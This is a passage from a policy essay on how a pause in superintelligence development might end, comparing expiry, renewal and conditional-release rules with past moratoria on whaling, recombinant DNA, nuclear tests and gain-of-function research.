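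Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over when the pause ends. The moratorium on commercial whaling supports his concern about international bodies. The International Whaling Commission voted for it in 1982 as a temporary measure and promised to review it by 1990. Lifting it takes a three-quarters majority, so a minority can block its end. It is still in force more than forty years after the vote, though many people are glad of that.

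Grace thinks a lasting stop is unlikely because AI is too valuable to give up for long. Leicht also expects the work to resume, but fears that it would do so without two of today's advantages, which are that several private companies lead the field and that democracies control most of the chip supply. Whaling is a poor comparison here, since few countries have ever thought their security depended on it. Superintelligence would keep attracting governments and investors throughout a pause, so Grace is probably right that a loose agreement among rivals would not last. Her argument is less reassuring about a treaty as strict as MIRI's, which would leave no country where work could restart.

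A pause among rivals is more likely to end too early. Suppose five companies join, and each has a 5% chance every month of leaving because of a new chief executive, a cash shortage or a suspicion that another company is cheating. The chance that all five stay for three months is 46%. If each company's monthly chance of leaving is 1%, the chance that all five stay rises to 86%. These figures assume that the companies decide independently, but in practice one company's departure would probably lead others to leave.

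### Expiry dates, votes and conditions

The text of the agreement can make either failure less likely, mainly through what happens if nobody acts.

| Rule | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The pause ends | The system may still be dangerous on that date |
| Renewal by vote | The pause ends | Members may keep extending it out of habit, or to hold back a rival |
| Release on set conditions | The pause continues | Members may disagree about whether the system meets the conditions, or it may never meet them |

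Automatic expiry is the best protection against a permanent ban, and it makes joining easier because every member knows the most it can lose. It also lets a company wait for the pause to end without doing any safety work. Ending the pause only when set conditions are met gives companies a reason to do that work, but Bostrom doubts that anyone can define the conditions precisely enough. MIRI's list of possible conditions includes years of success in solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, and a single, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. A pause with these conditions could easily last for decades, which Scher and colleagues accept.

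The length of a renewable pause depends on how readily members renew it. If each term is three months and each vote has an even chance of extending the pause, it will last six months on average. With an 80% chance of extension it will last an average of 15 months, and with a 95% chance, five years. It would help to require a simple majority for the first renewals and two-thirds after a year, so that a few nervous members could not keep the pause going alone.

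The rules work better together. A law could set a term of three months, let reviewers release a system early if it met the published conditions, and require a vote with stated reasons for each extension. When the pause expired, the system should return to the ordinary safety review; otherwise a company could win approval simply by waiting. An agreement between countries would also need to let each side leave after giving notice. A month's notice would give the others time to prepare and might give diplomats time to save the agreement.

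### Three earlier pauses

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous work before, and in three well-known cases the pause did end.

| Pause | Who stopped | Intended end | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists, voluntarily | A conference on the risks | 7 months |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | One year at first, renewable | 34 months |
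| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Researchers with US federal funding | A new review policy | 38 months |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, the scientists complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as the work proved less dangerous than people had feared.

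The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best precedent for a short pause with a clear task and a meeting at the end. But the biologists worked in a small academic field, published their results and had no investors waiting. Genentech, the company that did most to turn the technique into an industry, was founded only in 1976. The moratorium also had no inspectors, and at about the same time the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists did, and they already know how valuable their product is.

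The nuclear test moratorium is closer to a pause between the United States and China. President Eisenhower offered in August 1958 to stop testing for a year once talks on a treaty began, and to renew the halt if they went well. The Soviet Union stopped in early November, after two final tests. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. The halt continued for another 20 months with no formal commitment. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would. It exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb in history, which suggests that it had been preparing while the talks went on.

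Leicht could point to this case, since a rival prepared in secret and the pause ended in a burst of testing. But it lasted nearly three years without a treaty or inspectors, much longer than the pause Bostrom usually recommends. Large nuclear tests shake the ground and scatter radioactive dust, so each side knew within days when the other had resumed. A secret training run gives no comparable signal. Negotiators had trouble even with small underground nuclear tests, and the 1963 treaty exempted all underground tests. An AI treaty might likewise have to cover large data centres and leave out the research on algorithms that nobody can check.

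The American pause on gain-of-function research is the best test of a pause that ends when set conditions are met. On 17 October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious, until it had a policy for reviewing them. The pause held up 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them. Advisers took until May 2016 to deliver their recommendations, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. Influenza researchers had announced their own pause in January 2012, which was supposed to last 60 days but lasted a year.

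Both pauses overran badly, as Bostrom would expect, but both ended. The review that replaced the second pause examined only a handful of projects in its first years, and critics said that officials defined dangerous research too narrowly. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding. The government could impose these pauses easily because it funded the work, but it had no power over privately funded laboratories. AI companies raise their own money, so pausing them requires a law or their consent. Officials could let the virus pause drag on for three years because few people outside virology noticed it, whereas patients, investors and generals would keep pressing for a finished superintelligence to be switched on.
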